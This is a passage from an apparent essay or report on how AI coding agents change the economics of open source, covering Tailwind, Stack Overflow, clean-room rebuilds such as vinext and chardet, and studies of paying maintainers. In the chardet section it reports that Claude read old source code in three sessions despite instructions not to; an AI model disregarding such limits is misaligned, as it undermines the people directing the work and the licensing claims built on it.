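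It also treats every user as a benefit. Hansson's complaint about users who behave like dissatisfied customers suggests that some users take up more of a maintainer's time than their thanks justify. The maintainer is better off if an agent answers those users' questions. The contact that AI removes is more valuable to maintainers who sell something than to those who mainly receive requests for help.

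### What happened to Tailwind

Tailwind CSS is a free framework that programmers use to style web pages. Its maker, Tailwind Labs, earned money from ready-made page designs and templates. According to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75 of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*, one of these products had brought in more than $2 million a year by 2020, and the company had eight employees by 2024.

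In January 2026, Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, had just laid off three of his four engineers when he replied on GitHub to a proposal to make the documentation easier for AI models to read. He wrote that Tailwind was more popular than ever, but visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023, and revenue was down by nearly 80 percent. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Wathan explained that customers discovered the paid products only through the documentation.

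This roughly matches the model, in which use rises while visits and income fall. If the number of users had doubled since 2023, a 40 percent fall in total visits would mean 70 percent fewer visits per user.

But the model accounts for only part of the loss. If revenue had fallen only in line with visits, it would have dropped by about 40 percent. Assuming both figures cover the same period, Tailwind Labs was also earning two-thirds less from each visit. The most likely reason is that an agent can produce a page design on request, so fewer visitors needed to buy one. AI was competing with the product as well as reducing the number of customers who saw it, so bringing back the visits would not have recovered all the sales.

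PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs* reports that Vercel, Google AI Studio, Lovable and two other companies promised sponsorship within 48 hours of news of the layoffs. Several of these companies make tools that generate websites, often with Tailwind, so they had a business reason to keep it going. Corporate sponsors were already paying about $1 million a year, which had not been enough to save the engineers' jobs.

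Sponsorship can depend on visits too. In *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??*, a post on the forum of Django, a framework for building websites in Python, the writer worries that fewer readers would greatly weaken Django's appeal to sponsors, whose marketing departments pay to be seen. The writer had no traffic figures for Django, but the point shows that sponsorship does not belong wholly in *α*. A company that sponsors a package because its product needs it will keep paying without an audience, but one buying publicity may not.

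In September 2026 the online-shopping company Shopify bought Tailwind Labs for an undisclosed price. Programmers were then installing its framework, Tailwind CSS, more than 110 million times a week. Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, says that the framework will keep its permissive licence and that his team will keep maintaining it. Tailwind Labs has closed its paid products to new customers and no longer tries to build a business around the framework.

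Tailwind's business failed for roughly the reason the economists gave, but the project survived, as Whitacre would expect. It survived because Shopify builds its own products with Tailwind and can pay for the work without selling anything to Tailwind's users. The team's income used to depend on visits to the documentation and now depends on Shopify's plans. So *α* rose sharply for these maintainers while their work stayed inside the market economy, as the embedded view would suggest.

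Few packages can count on the same rescue. Scott (2026), in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*, cites a 2025 survey of web developers in which 51 percent used Tailwind, more than any rival. The podcast Front-End Fire's *Tailwind Has a New Home* (2026) calls the sale the latest of several in which companies acquired open-source projects for their teams. Buyers will choose projects they already rely on and whose makers they have heard of. A maintainer who sells a little consulting on an obscure package could lose as large a share of their income without anyone noticing.

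### The emptying of Stack Overflow

Contact between programmers has fallen most sharply at Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's questions. Malo and colleagues counted 986 new questions there in September 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014, the busiest month.

AI did not cause all of the decline. Malo and colleagues put the fall since 2022 at 99.1 percent, which implies that people asked about 110,000 questions a month that year, so monthly questions had fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT appeared. But they also cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity dropped further after ChatGPT's release than on comparable forums.

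Most of the people who left first were casual users. Lefrere and colleagues report that Quinn and Gutt studied the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow and found that committed members reduced their activity much less than occasional ones, and that the remaining questions were harder and more original. They also cite Burtch and colleagues, who found that the quality of answers declined.

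Stack Overflow is good evidence that programmers will give up almost all contact with other people when a machine answers faster, so a *v* of 0.7 is not far-fetched. It is weaker evidence about the supply of software, because a maintainer can keep improving a package that nobody visits, while people on Stack Overflow could not answer questions that nobody asked. Other users also answered many of the questions, so those never reached a maintainer.

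### Borrowed numbers and a fixed cost of publishing

Koren and colleagues had to take most of their parameters from outside open source. Their value of *σ*, 1.5, comes from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles in the United States between 1994 and 2002. They think packages are less interchangeable than games, so they regard this value as an upper limit. *β* comes from research on how companies in general use software and labour, and *θ* comes from experiments in which AI assistants raised programmers' productivity by 26 to 56 percent. Only *γ* is based on open-source data, the distribution of stars on GitHub.

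The fall in published packages to 30 percent does not depend on any of the four borrowed values, because it follows directly from the assumption that AI-mediated users bring no reward. The threshold for *α* is also fairly stable. It falls only from 0.84 to 0.72 when *β* is set to 2/3, which Koren and colleagues consider a plausible upper limit. Users' benefit is more sensitive to these values. If *σ* were 1.2, and *γ* were adjusted to keep matching the data on stars, users would keep 50 percent of their former benefit instead of 64 percent.

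The value of *v* is assumed for a scenario, and nobody has measured it directly. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions within two years to show how fast it has spread. That estimate doesn't measure *v*, because a programmer can let an agent write the code and still read a package's documentation before choosing the package.

A more serious weakness is that the model keeps the cost of publishing fixed, although agents can also write documentation and prepare a package for release. If this cost fell by 70 percent, as much as the reward did, publishing a package in the example would cost $300 instead of $1,000. Developers would again publish 500 packages, but they would write only 600. The average published package would be a third worse, and users would be about as well off as they were before AI.

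That version fits the recent data better than a collapse in numbers does. New packages have been appearing on PyPI and crates.io faster since early 2025, whereas the original model predicts a decline in the long run. Koren and colleagues could reply that the long run has not begun yet, and that many maintainers are still benefiting from rewards they earned earlier. The model gives no dates, so the growth so far can't refute it.

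The model also leaves out maintenance. In it, a package needs no further work once its developer has written and published it. In reality, the licence lets others keep distributing old code even if its author gives up, as happened when Koçulu withdrew left-pad, so a loss of rewards would show up first as packages that people can still download but nobody repairs. Counts of new packages would not show this, and could even rise as agents made it easier to publish a package and then abandon it.

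### Companies, teams and packages that nobody visited

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out two important parts of open source, teamwork and companies that sell software and support to other companies. They say larger teams would soften the damage only slightly. On business sales, they cite a market report in which large enterprises accounted for more than 69 percent of revenue from open-source services in 2022. A bank that contracts for database support pays whether its programmers read the documentation or ask an agent. This income belongs mostly in *α*, although it goes to few projects.

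Linux is probably the safest project, because nearly all its maintainers work for companies that need it to work, and a drop in visitors to its website wouldn't change that. Projects that attract individual programmers and sell them something are the most exposed, especially if an AI agent can imitate what they sell, as with Tailwind Labs.

AI-mediated use takes little away from the maintainers of packages deep inside other software, because package managers had cut off contact between author and user long before coding agents existed. Few of the people whose programs contained left-pad, for example, had chosen it. People maintained packages like this anyway, for their own use, out of duty or because an employer needed them. The paper notes that infrastructure packages can have many dependent programs and little direct visibility, but its model treats all packages alike apart from their quality.

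## Whether people still share code that anyone can generate

Koren and colleagues assume that coding agents build programs out of existing packages, so people keep using open-source code even if they stop visiting the projects. But an agent can also write what it needs from scratch. If that becomes cheaper, companies lose one of their main reasons for sharing code, which is to avoid paying for the same work many times.

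### When sharing saves money

The earlier illustration of ten companies sharing the cost of a web server works for any component. Suppose a firm would pay *C* to build it alone. If all ten build it together, each pays a tenth of *C* plus *k*, the cost of joining a shared project, which includes agreeing on a design and fitting the result to the firm's own systems. Sharing pays if

0.9*C* > *k*

Suppose joining costs each firm $5,000 (*k*). If the component costs $200,000 to build, sharing saves each firm $180,000, far more than the cost of joining. If agents bring the building cost down to $4,000, sharing saves each firm only $3,600, which is less than the cost of joining, so each does better alone.

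The firms also have to keep the component working. Let *M* be what one firm would spend on repairs and security over the component's life if it kept its own version. If a shared project divides this cost ten ways too, the condition becomes

0.9(*C* + *M*) > *k*

With *M* at $15,000, sharing saves each firm $17,100, even though the code costs only $4,000 to write. Sharing would still save money if agents wrote the code for free. It becomes worthwhile again once *M* exceeds only about $1,600 over the component's whole life.

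*M* may not fall when *C* does, because ten separate versions have ten different sets of flaws, and AI helps attackers look for them. But if agents became good enough at repairs to cut *M* to $1,000, sharing would save only $4,500, and the firms would again do better alone. Agents might also lower *k* by adapting shared code to each firm's systems, but they are less likely to resolve disagreements among the ten firms about what the code should do.

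### Small packages

Anyone can install an existing package without bearing any of *C*. But they still have to learn how it works, keep up with new versions and trust a stranger, and for a few lines of code that can be more trouble than generating a replacement.

Julien Danjou maintains tenacity, a Python library that retries failed operations, such as a request to a server that does not answer. Good retry code waits longer after each failure and randomizes the wait, so that thousands of programs do not all retry at once. As Danjou explains in *Open Source After the Extraction*, anyone can now ask Claude for this code and get something good enough in 30 seconds. He thinks tenacity now competes with code that people generate on the spot rather than with other libraries.

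Yet tenacity was downloaded 240 million times in the month before he wrote. That does not refute him, because many of those downloads probably came from automated systems and from other packages that depend on tenacity, so the number could stay high long after programmers stopped choosing it for new programs. Malo and colleagues found that downloads from npm and PyPI overall grew faster after February 2025. Agents repeatedly installing the same packages may explain part of this, but the faster growth is hard to reconcile with programmers generally moving away from shared code.

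Danjou also worries about his own motivation. In 2007 he started awesome, a program that arranges windows on a screen, because he wanted one he liked. He kept maintaining it because other people used it, reported bugs and sent patches. Someone who generates their own replacement does none of this and does not appear in the download count.

### Building instead of buying

The best evidence that organisations now build software they used to buy is a McKinsey survey, cited by Malo and colleagues, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In May and June 2026, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped buying at least one program or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

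One small feature is enough to count towards the 32 percent, and the survey did not measure how much money was at stake or whether the replacements worked. National statistics show no shift towards in-house software. Between 2022 and 2025, packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American companies' software investment, while in-house software fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. But these statistics value in-house software by what its developers earn, so they would not reflect the extra output if a team built twice as much for the same pay.

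A company that builds its own tool instead of buying one may use more open source, since AI agents often assemble programs from open-source packages. Some people also publish what they build. Malo and colleagues found that projects that their creators described as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new GitHub projects in 2022 to 11.9 in the latest twelve months.

Fewer people may be working on each project, though. In a small sample of such alternatives, projects started before ChatGPT's release had a median of 167 contributors, and newer ones had 4. Older projects have had more time to attract people, so the gap exaggerates any change. But one person with a coding agent can now finish a first version without recruiting anyone.

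### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

An agent can replace much larger programs if it can find out exactly what they do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares this with Compaq's 1982 copy of the IBM BIOS, the software that starts a computer. One Compaq team studied the BIOS and wrote a specification, and another team built a new BIOS from it. Programmers call this a clean-room rebuild because the people who write the new code never see the old code. It used to take weeks or months, and Willison says agents can do a version of it in hours.

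An open-source licence may not prevent such a rebuild. Copyright covers an author's code, along with copies and close adaptations of it, but not the job the code does. The licence binds people who need the author's permission, and someone who writes new code for the same job does not need it. Bleasel therefore advises companies not to count on a licence to hold off competitors for much longer.

A project's tests make it easier to rebuild because they describe its behaviour in a form a computer can check. In February 2026 the makers of tldraw proposed hiding their tests so that nobody could use them to rebuild the program. Steve Ruiz later said this was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. But in October the programmer Theo Browne had agents translate the compiler for TypeScript, an extended form of JavaScript, into another programming language. The new compiler passes nearly all of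 the original's tests for correct behaviour.

### Cloudflare's copy of Next.js

Next.js is a free framework for building websites. Its maker, Vercel, earns money by hosting sites built with it. Cloudflare also sells hosting, but its programmers had found Next.js hard to adapt to their servers. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes how he and an AI model wrote a replacement, vinext, in February 2026, after attempts at several companies had failed. He gave the AI one task at a time, ran the tests, and gave it any errors to fix. Within a week, vinext covered 94 percent of the functions that Next.js offers programmers, and the AI had cost about $1,100.

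That figure leaves out Faulkner's pay and years of work by other people. He took tests directly from Next.js and built on Vite, an open-source tool that already did much of the hardest work. He says the project would have gone much worse without the tests, the thorough documentation or Vite. The rebuild shows how cheap a replacement can be, but it doesn't show how to escape a licence, because Next.js has a permissive one and Cloudflare could have copied the code for free.

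Outsiders soon found serious flaws. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced seven, two of them critical. Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, describe 24 findings, some of which overlapped with Vercel's. Their security firm, Hacktron, had run its own AI on the code overnight and confirmed the findings by hand. In the worst case, one visitor to a website could receive another visitor's login details. The tests had missed this because they sent only one request at a time.

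Another flaw was a missing privacy safeguard. To save time, Next.js stores the answers to some requests and reuses them, but it does not reuse one person's private answer for somebody else. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, this safeguard grew out of failures on live websites and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. Vinext passed its tests without it, and could send the first user's profile to everyone. Hacktron has an interest in finding AI-written code unsafe, but Cloudflare fixed the flaws. Pedhapati and Jaiswal also say that first versions by human programmers are just as fragile.

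Vinext reached its first beta about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) declared version 1.0 ready for production on 28 September. Building most of the functions had taken a week, and making them dependable took another seven months. Cloudflare's agents still check Vercel's latest changes to Next.js every day, so Cloudflare relies on Vercel's programmers to decide what comes next. If copies like this took enough of Vercel's customers, nobody might be left to pay for the original.

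### Chardet and the future of copyleft

The most disputed rebuild is of chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding so that letters such as é display correctly. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a mild copyleft licence that lets closed programs use a library but requires changes to the library itself to stay under the same terms. Pilgrim left the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet for more than a decade. The LGPL kept chardet out of the standard library, the set of packages that comes with Python.

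On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released a version of chardet that Claude had rewritten, and put it under the permissive MIT licence. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that it was 41 times faster than the previous version and slightly more accurate. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and said that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He argued that the maintainers knew the old code far too well for this to be a clean-room rebuild, according to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026). Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to make an independent work, and that a comparison tool had found almost no similarity between the versions.

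Corbet thinks low similarity proves little. If an AI translated chardet into another programming language, the two versions would look very different, but most people would still call the translation a derived work. Claude's training data also almost certainly included the old versions. Blanchard later acknowledged that, despite his instructions, Claude had read old source code in three sessions. He says it read only files he had mostly written himself or the parts that define how other programs call chardet.

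Lawyers have been more sympathetic to Blanchard. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that licence, because nobody had identified protected material from the old version in it (quoted in Willison 2026). The lawyer Heather Meeker writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that this is probably right under copyright law. No court has ruled, and Fontana's argument would fail if someone found copied material in the new version.

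Blanchard later chose an even looser licence, partly because courts may decide that nobody owns the copyright in code written by AI. Such a ruling would hardly affect developers who want to give code away without conditions, but it would be a serious problem for those who want copyleft, because an author without a copyright cannot require others to share their changes.

Corbet points out that this method threatens all software licences, including those on closed programs. Anyone with a copy of a closed program can observe what it does and ask an agent to imitate it, as the Craft suite's developers set out to do with Photoshop. Copyleft would lose its force, along with some of the restrictions Stallman invented it to fight.

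Meeker doubts that many people will rewrite code just to escape copyleft, because they would then have to maintain their version and persuade others to trust it. Complying with the licence is usually cheaper. Copyleft also had gaps before AI. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Fontana explained that the GPL, the GNU Project's main copyleft licence, requires people to share their source code only when they distribute a program. A company can therefore run a modified program on its own servers without sharing the code. The AGPL was meant to close this gap but often ended up helping companies that sell closed versions of the same software, and Fontana calls licences "very brittle tools".

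Some projects still want a stronger licence. Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on recent Apple computers, is moving its code from the MIT licence to the GPL, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). A Russian news report, *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), says commercial imitators had taken unfinished code and either removed the credits or used AI to rewrite it and hide its origin. The MIT licence already required them to keep the copyright notice on copied code. The GPL also requires them to share their changes, but Asahi's developers will still have to prove that somebody copied their work.

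### Cal.com closes its code and Discourse does not

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, closed its source in April 2026. The company said that because AI tools can find flaws in code, keeping it open was "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Discourse, which makes software for online forums, publicly disagreed a few days later and kept its code open. Bleasel sides with Discourse because he thinks users trust open code when other people have read it.

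Both companies have a point. The same AI tools help attackers and defenders, so security depends on whether maintainers can fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and many maintainers cannot keep up with the reports they already receive. But closing the code keeps out well-meaning people who look for flaws, such as those who examined vinext, and attackers can still probe a closed service from outside.

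Cal.com also had a commercial reason to close its code, whether or not it influenced the decision. The company sold an open alternative to the booking service Calendly, and a competitor with an AI agent could now offer an even cheaper one. Bleasel considers such businesses the most exposed to having their software rebuilt. Cal.com left a smaller version available under the MIT licence, without features such as team accounts.

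### Paying for people when the code is free

Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that, according to its creator Jarred Sumner, "makes $0 in revenue". OpenAI announced a deal for Astral, which makes the Python tools uv and Ruff. Both companies sell agents that write code, and they could have copied the tools' code for free. Bleasel concludes that they were paying for the people. They probably also wanted influence over the tools' future, but that depends largely on employing the programmers whom users trust to decide what goes into the next version.

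Cloudflare made a similar choice with Vite, the tool vinext is built on. *VoidZero is joining Cloudflare* (You, 2026) announced in June that the team behind Vite was joining the company and that Vite would remain open source. These deals are good evidence that maintainers' knowledge is still scarce, at least for tools that large companies care about, but we can infer little from them about what the maintainer of an obscure package could earn.

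Upkeep is also scarce. Agents can set up a server in minutes, which has made it much easier for people to host open-source programs themselves, but somebody still has to watch the server and repair it, and many people would rather pay for that. AI tools create more than 60 percent of new databases at Supabase, a company that sells hosting for its own open-source database software.

### Changing software for oneself

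AI code generation also makes open source more useful. In 1980 MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab received a new Xerox printer. Stallman had changed the old printer's software so that it told people when their documents were ready, but he could not do the same for the new one because he could not get its source code. Few people could have used that code even if Xerox had published it. According to Bleasel, Willison argues that language models finally make the freedom to change software practical for ordinary users, who can copy a program and have an agent alter it.

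This gives users a new reason to prefer open code, but it may also weaken their reason to contribute. In the earlier example from Raymond, maintaining a private change took twelve hours a year, while submitting it to the maintainers took three hours once. If an agent cut the yearly work to one hour, submitting the change would save time only if the user needed it for more than three years. An agent could speed up the submission too, but persuading the maintainers would still take a person's time. If more users kept their changes private, maintainers would have fewer to review, but everyone else would miss the useful ones.

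New projects can nevertheless attract many people quickly. OpenClaw became one of GitHub's most popular projects within months, although Steinberger had built it with AI. In the Craft suite's first twelve days, Malo and colleagues counted 2,075 outsiders who reported problems or made requests and 876 who proposed changes to the code. Most of those people presumably had access to an agent and could have started their own programs, but a shared project gave them other users, a direction and a chance to work on something many people had noticed.

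### What each view explains

Companies' decisions fit the embedded view well. Cloudflare gives vinext away to sell hosting, and Cal.com closed its code once open code seemed to put its service at risk. Danjou expects companies' needs to dominate the open source that remains, turning it from a community into a supply chain. Even then, companies would keep sharing code where maintaining it alone would cost more than cooperating.

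The gift view better explains why individuals publish programs they could have kept private. An AI agent can prepare the code and instructions, so a mild wish to help or be noticed may be enough reason to publish. Supporting strangers who come to depend on the program requires a much stronger motive.

Benkler's theory helps explain why open-source projects attract crowds, since outsiders can still spot problems and opportunities that the founders missed. But it also assumes that people need others' help to improve a program very much. With an AI agent, they can choose whatever task suits them, as Benkler hoped, and finish it on a private copy that nobody else will ever use.

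## Whether money spoils voluntary work, and how maintainers are being paid

Maintaining a program that strangers depend on takes time, and pay can help maintainers keep giving that time when their other rewards shrink. But some psychologists and economists think that paying volunteers can make them less willing to work, an effect they call crowding out.

### Why an offer of money can backfire

The classic example is blood donation. As Benkler recounts, Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where all donors were volunteers, with the United States, where the supply was largely commercial. British blood gave fewer patients hepatitis, and British hospitals wasted less of it and ran short less often. Titmuss concluded that a market in blood makes people less willing to give. The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed that the American system was flawed but thought donors and sellers might be different people.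 In that case, paying sellers would not affect donors, and American blood might be worse just because payment attracted people with infections.

Later researchers asked why the same person might do less when offered money. Benkler cites two reasons from the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Edward Deci. People may feel that someone else now controls work they used to direct themselves. They may also lose self-esteem, because the offer implies that they would not have done the right thing without it.

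Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain crowding out with a model in which the person offering money knows something the worker does not, such as how unpleasant the task is. Suppose a volunteer values fixing a fault at $100. They think there is a three-in-four chance that the repair is easy and costs them $60 worth of effort, and a one-in-four chance that it is miserable and costs $150. The expected cost is $82.50, so they would do it unpaid. Now a company that knows the code offers $60. The volunteer reasons that nobody would pay for an easy repair, so this one must be miserable. They still accept, because $160 is more than $150. But when a similar fault appears later and nobody offers money, they don't fix it.

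These theories also imply that payment can add to motivation. People tend to welcome money they see as recognition and resent money they see as control. Benkler points out that a grant awarded by other researchers raises an academic's standing, while a fee from a company with an interest in the result damages it. Payment should also help people who want to do the work but lack the time. Very small sums are riskier, since they may put off volunteers without attracting anyone else. A maintainer should therefore do more with a grant to carry out their own plans, but might do less if a stranger offers them $20 to fix a bug by Friday.

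### Debian's paid release managers

In 2006 Debian, a free operating system built around Linux, had nearly a thousand volunteer developers and a history of late releases. That September its elected leader, Anthony Towns, and several other developers announced a fund called Dunc-Tank. According to LWN's *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org*, the fund would pay Debian's two release managers to work full-time for a month each, so that the next version could come out on 4 December. Its donation page listed $6,000 for each manager. Debian's *Results for General Resolution* (2006) records that members voted not to object and to wish such projects success.

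Twelve days after the vote, 17 people, including Julien Danjou, who now maintains tenacity, signed a protest titled *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* (Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues, 2006). They complained that Debian now had two classes of developer and that the unpaid majority's work seemed to count for less. They said that some people had already left and others had given up packages or cut back. But they did not mind that companies had paid people to work on Debian for years. They argued that a company pays for improvements it needs itself, whereas Dunc-Tank created employers and employees inside the project. They objected to control and status more than to money, as one would expect from Frey and Deci's account.

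The paid work went well. Towns told Tay (2007) that the number of release-blocking bugs fell from 200 to 100 during Steve Langasek's month, and from about 100 to between 50 and 75 during Andreas Barth's. Byfield reports in *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash* that Barth could fix a couple of bugs a day, whereas one bug had taken him several days in his spare time. But Barth wrote that some people who used to do good work had drastically reduced their involvement.

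Debian missed its release date, and the new version came out in April 2007. Practical Technology's *Disgruntled Debian developers delay Etch* cited Barth and blamed developers who had deliberately slowed down, but Barth said this was not what he meant. Towns pointed to problems in the kernel and the installer, which the release managers were not responsible for fixing. Some opponents set up a rival project, Dunc-Bank, and searched for bugs, hoping to delay the release. They found many, which made the release better.

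Debian had often been late before anyone received money, so nobody can say how much delay the dispute caused. Reactions also varied, and one developer replied to the protest, in *Re: Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* (2006), that he felt more motivated when others were paid because more would get done. Still, the case shows that payment may discourage the people who don't receive it, which is easy to miss when looking only at those who do. Towns said that both managers were still working just as hard afterwards in the time they had, and any loss of motivation was among the people who got nothing.

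There is some evidence of the same effect elsewhere. The Internet Bug Bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws in important software. *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* found that the bounty discouraged projects' own contributors from reporting flaws. They may have resented the payments, or they may have sensibly moved on to other work once outsiders had a reason to report flaws.

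### Apache contributors who received pay

In *Understanding the Motivations, Participation and Performance of Open Source Software Developers*, Roberts, Hann and Slaughter looked for crowding out among paid contributors. They surveyed 288 contributors to three Apache projects and combined the answers with records of their contributions. They measured pay by the number of hours a week each contributor was paid to work on Apache, and enjoyment by how important contributors rated four reasons for taking part, such as fun and a sense of achievement.

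The correlations between paid hours and the ratings of these four reasons ranged from −0.03 to 0.08, too close to zero to be meaningful. If pay crowded out enjoyment, people with more paid hours should have rated the reasons lower. They also contributed more. AcaWiki's *Understanding the motivations, participation, and performance of open source software developers* reports a response rate of only 30 percent, although Roberts and colleagues found that respondents resembled other contributors in rank and past contributions.

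Comparing paid contributors with volunteers can miss a drop in enjoyment among those who were hired. Suppose companies hire volunteers who rate their enjoyment at 4.8 out of 5, and the job lowers it to 4.3. If the remaining volunteers average 4.1, the employees still enjoy the work more than the volunteers do, even though they enjoy it less than before. People who stopped enjoying the work after being hired may also have left Apache and never received the survey.

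Omidmand and Nosratabadi found a positive link between money and enjoyment. This counts against a strong crowding-out effect, but they say it cannot rule one out within individuals. They also found that the correlation between enjoyment and effort was 0.10 in settings with payments or prizes and 0.51 in settings without them, as crowding-out theory predicts. However, three of the four samples without rewards came from a single article, so they did not count the comparison as a valid test. They recommend following the same contributors before and after pay begins.

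### GitHub Sponsors

Two studies have examined GitHub Sponsors, a scheme launched in May 2019 that lets individuals and companies give developers money, either monthly or once. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 100,000 GitHub users and difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. After the launch, people who joined the scheme created 54 percent more new projects a month relative to similar people who did not join.

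Conti and colleagues then compared members who received their first sponsorship with members who had no sponsors. After their first sponsorship, members started 16 percent fewer new projects and opened fewer issues, but they made as many commits as before. The fall did not seem to depend on the amount of money. GitHub at first matched up to $5,000 of a member's sponsorships for a year. When the matching ended, some members' sponsorship income roughly halved, but their activity hardly changed. Conti and colleagues concluded that receiving money may crowd out the motivation to create new tools for others.

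Both results have other possible explanations. The study counted everyone who had joined by June 2022 as a member from the launch onwards. Someone who became more active in 2020 may have joined in 2021 for that reason, so part of the 54 percent could be a cause of joining rather than an effect. A developer who writes just as much code but starts fewer projects may be taking better care of the ones that people sponsor.

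*Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, by Medappa, Tunc and Li, supports the second of these explanations. It found that sponsored developers did more maintenance work, such as reviewing pull requests, and wrote as many pull requests of their own as before. They also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow. This is mostly good news for projects that are short of reviewers. But the paper also found that sponsorship crowded out some creative work among the people most involved in open source, and discouraging those people may hurt a project most.

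*GitHub Sponsors* (2022) reported a survey in which most sponsored developers said that sponsorship had not affected them. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that the number of followers was the best predictor of who received sponsorship. The scheme therefore rewards well-known people more than maintainers of packages that programmers install without noticing.

The sums are also small. GitHub's *$100 million for open source* reports that sponsors have given more than $100 million to over 70,000 maintainers and organisations in about seven years. That averages around $1,400 each over the whole period. Some earn far more, and Caleb Porzio, who makes the web tools Livewire and Alpine.js, earned enough to quit his job. Giving has sped up, with the latest $10 million taking five months. At that rate sponsors give $24 million a year, about 0.3 percent of what organisations are estimated to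 invest in open source. More people are seeking a share too. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) counts 49,148 users who could receive sponsorship in March 2026, more than three times as many as in June 2022.

### Why ESLint stopped paying outsiders

The ESLint project, which makes a program that checks JavaScript code for likely mistakes, has tried several ways of paying people, starting with its own team. In *支付贡献者一年的费用* (2020), a Chinese edition of the project's review of its first year of payments, the team reported that its leading members' participation had slowly increased. More recently, the project has paid its senior members $80 an hour.

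In 2022 the project also began paying outsiders for any substantial contribution, including documentation and answers to other users' questions. It set aside $1,000 a month at first and later 10 percent of its income. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) gives the yearly totals:

| Year | Paid to outside contributors |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $7,900 |
| 2023 | $4,500 |
| 2024 | $14,100 |
| 2025 | $24,680 |

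Most first-time contributors had not known about the money, but it encouraged some to return. Many people who later joined the team also discovered the project through the programme. The project's founder, Nicholas Zakas, considered the programme a success and could afford its growing cost.

Zakas ended ESLint's contributor pool on 13 November 2026 because of AI. The team had decided that AI-generated changes should not qualify for payment, since the money was meant for people who had taken the time to learn how ESLint works. It asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, but some did not, and better models made undisclosed use harder to detect. Then people Zakas calls "AI monitors" began searching the monthly payment reports for suspects and sending him private warnings about particular accounts. He wrote that this "took the joy out of the contributor pool".

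There is little sign here that money spoiled the contributors' motivation. The scheme failed because it was meant to pay for human effort, but the team could see only the finished code. The ESLint team still welcomed useful AI-written changes, so it could have paid for results without asking who produced them. But anyone with a coding agent could then have submitted changes for money, and the team would have had to review them all. Schemes that pay for security reports have had this problem. curl ended its bounty in January, and in October Google paused its own rewards for finding flaws in open-source software because its staff could not keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

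### Other ways to pay

Whitacre sorts funding for open source into commercial sales, taxation and what he calls social validation, in which companies give partly because others approve. The main schemes assume different things about why maintainers work, and they reward different things:

| Scheme | Source of the money | What it mainly rewards | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Pledge | Companies' yearly promises | Use, if companies pay for what they depend on | Gift |
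| Open Source Endowment | Returns on invested donations | Depends on how it chooses recipients | Gift |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | German public money | Work | Third way of organising production |
| AI companies' security grants | Companies that sell AI tools | Work on security | Embedded labour |
| "Spotify" payments | AI platforms | Measured use | Embedded labour |

When the Open Source Pledge began in 2024, it asked each member company to give maintainers at least $2,000 a year for every developer it employed. A company with 50 developers would pay $100,000 a year. If it divided that equally among 1,000 packages, each would get $100. A package used by 2,000 such companies would receive $200,000 a year if they all took part, but $2,000 if one in a hundred did. The Pledge fits the gift view because companies give without buying anything in particular, although many have a business reason to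 keep the packages maintained.

An endowment invests donations and spends only the returns. At a 4 percent return, it needs $10 million in donations to pay out $400,000 a year. This is a slow way to raise money, but the income continues when donors lose interest and doesn't depend on anyone visiting a project's website.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency runs the Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on software that many others rely on. This is close to Benkler's suggestion that public bodies could pay for integration without taking control of the result. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) estimated the fund's effect by projecting what each project's activity would have been without the money. Funded projects had about 2.4 times as many commits as projected, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The number of contributors rose by an estimated 3 percent, which could easily be due to chance.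 The paper treats these results as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its precise size, because other influences on the projects were hard to remove. The results suggest that public money leads existing contributors to do more work but does not bring in people who could replace them.

AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for security, since their coding agents are more useful when the packages they install are safe. GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, runs a Secure Open Source Fund that offers money, security tools and expert advice. Such grants help with security work, which AI has increased, but they pay for the work the funder cares about, which the maintainer may not think most urgent. Some AI companies also give money without specifying the work. ESLint (2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code reviews, donates $1,000 a month to the project.

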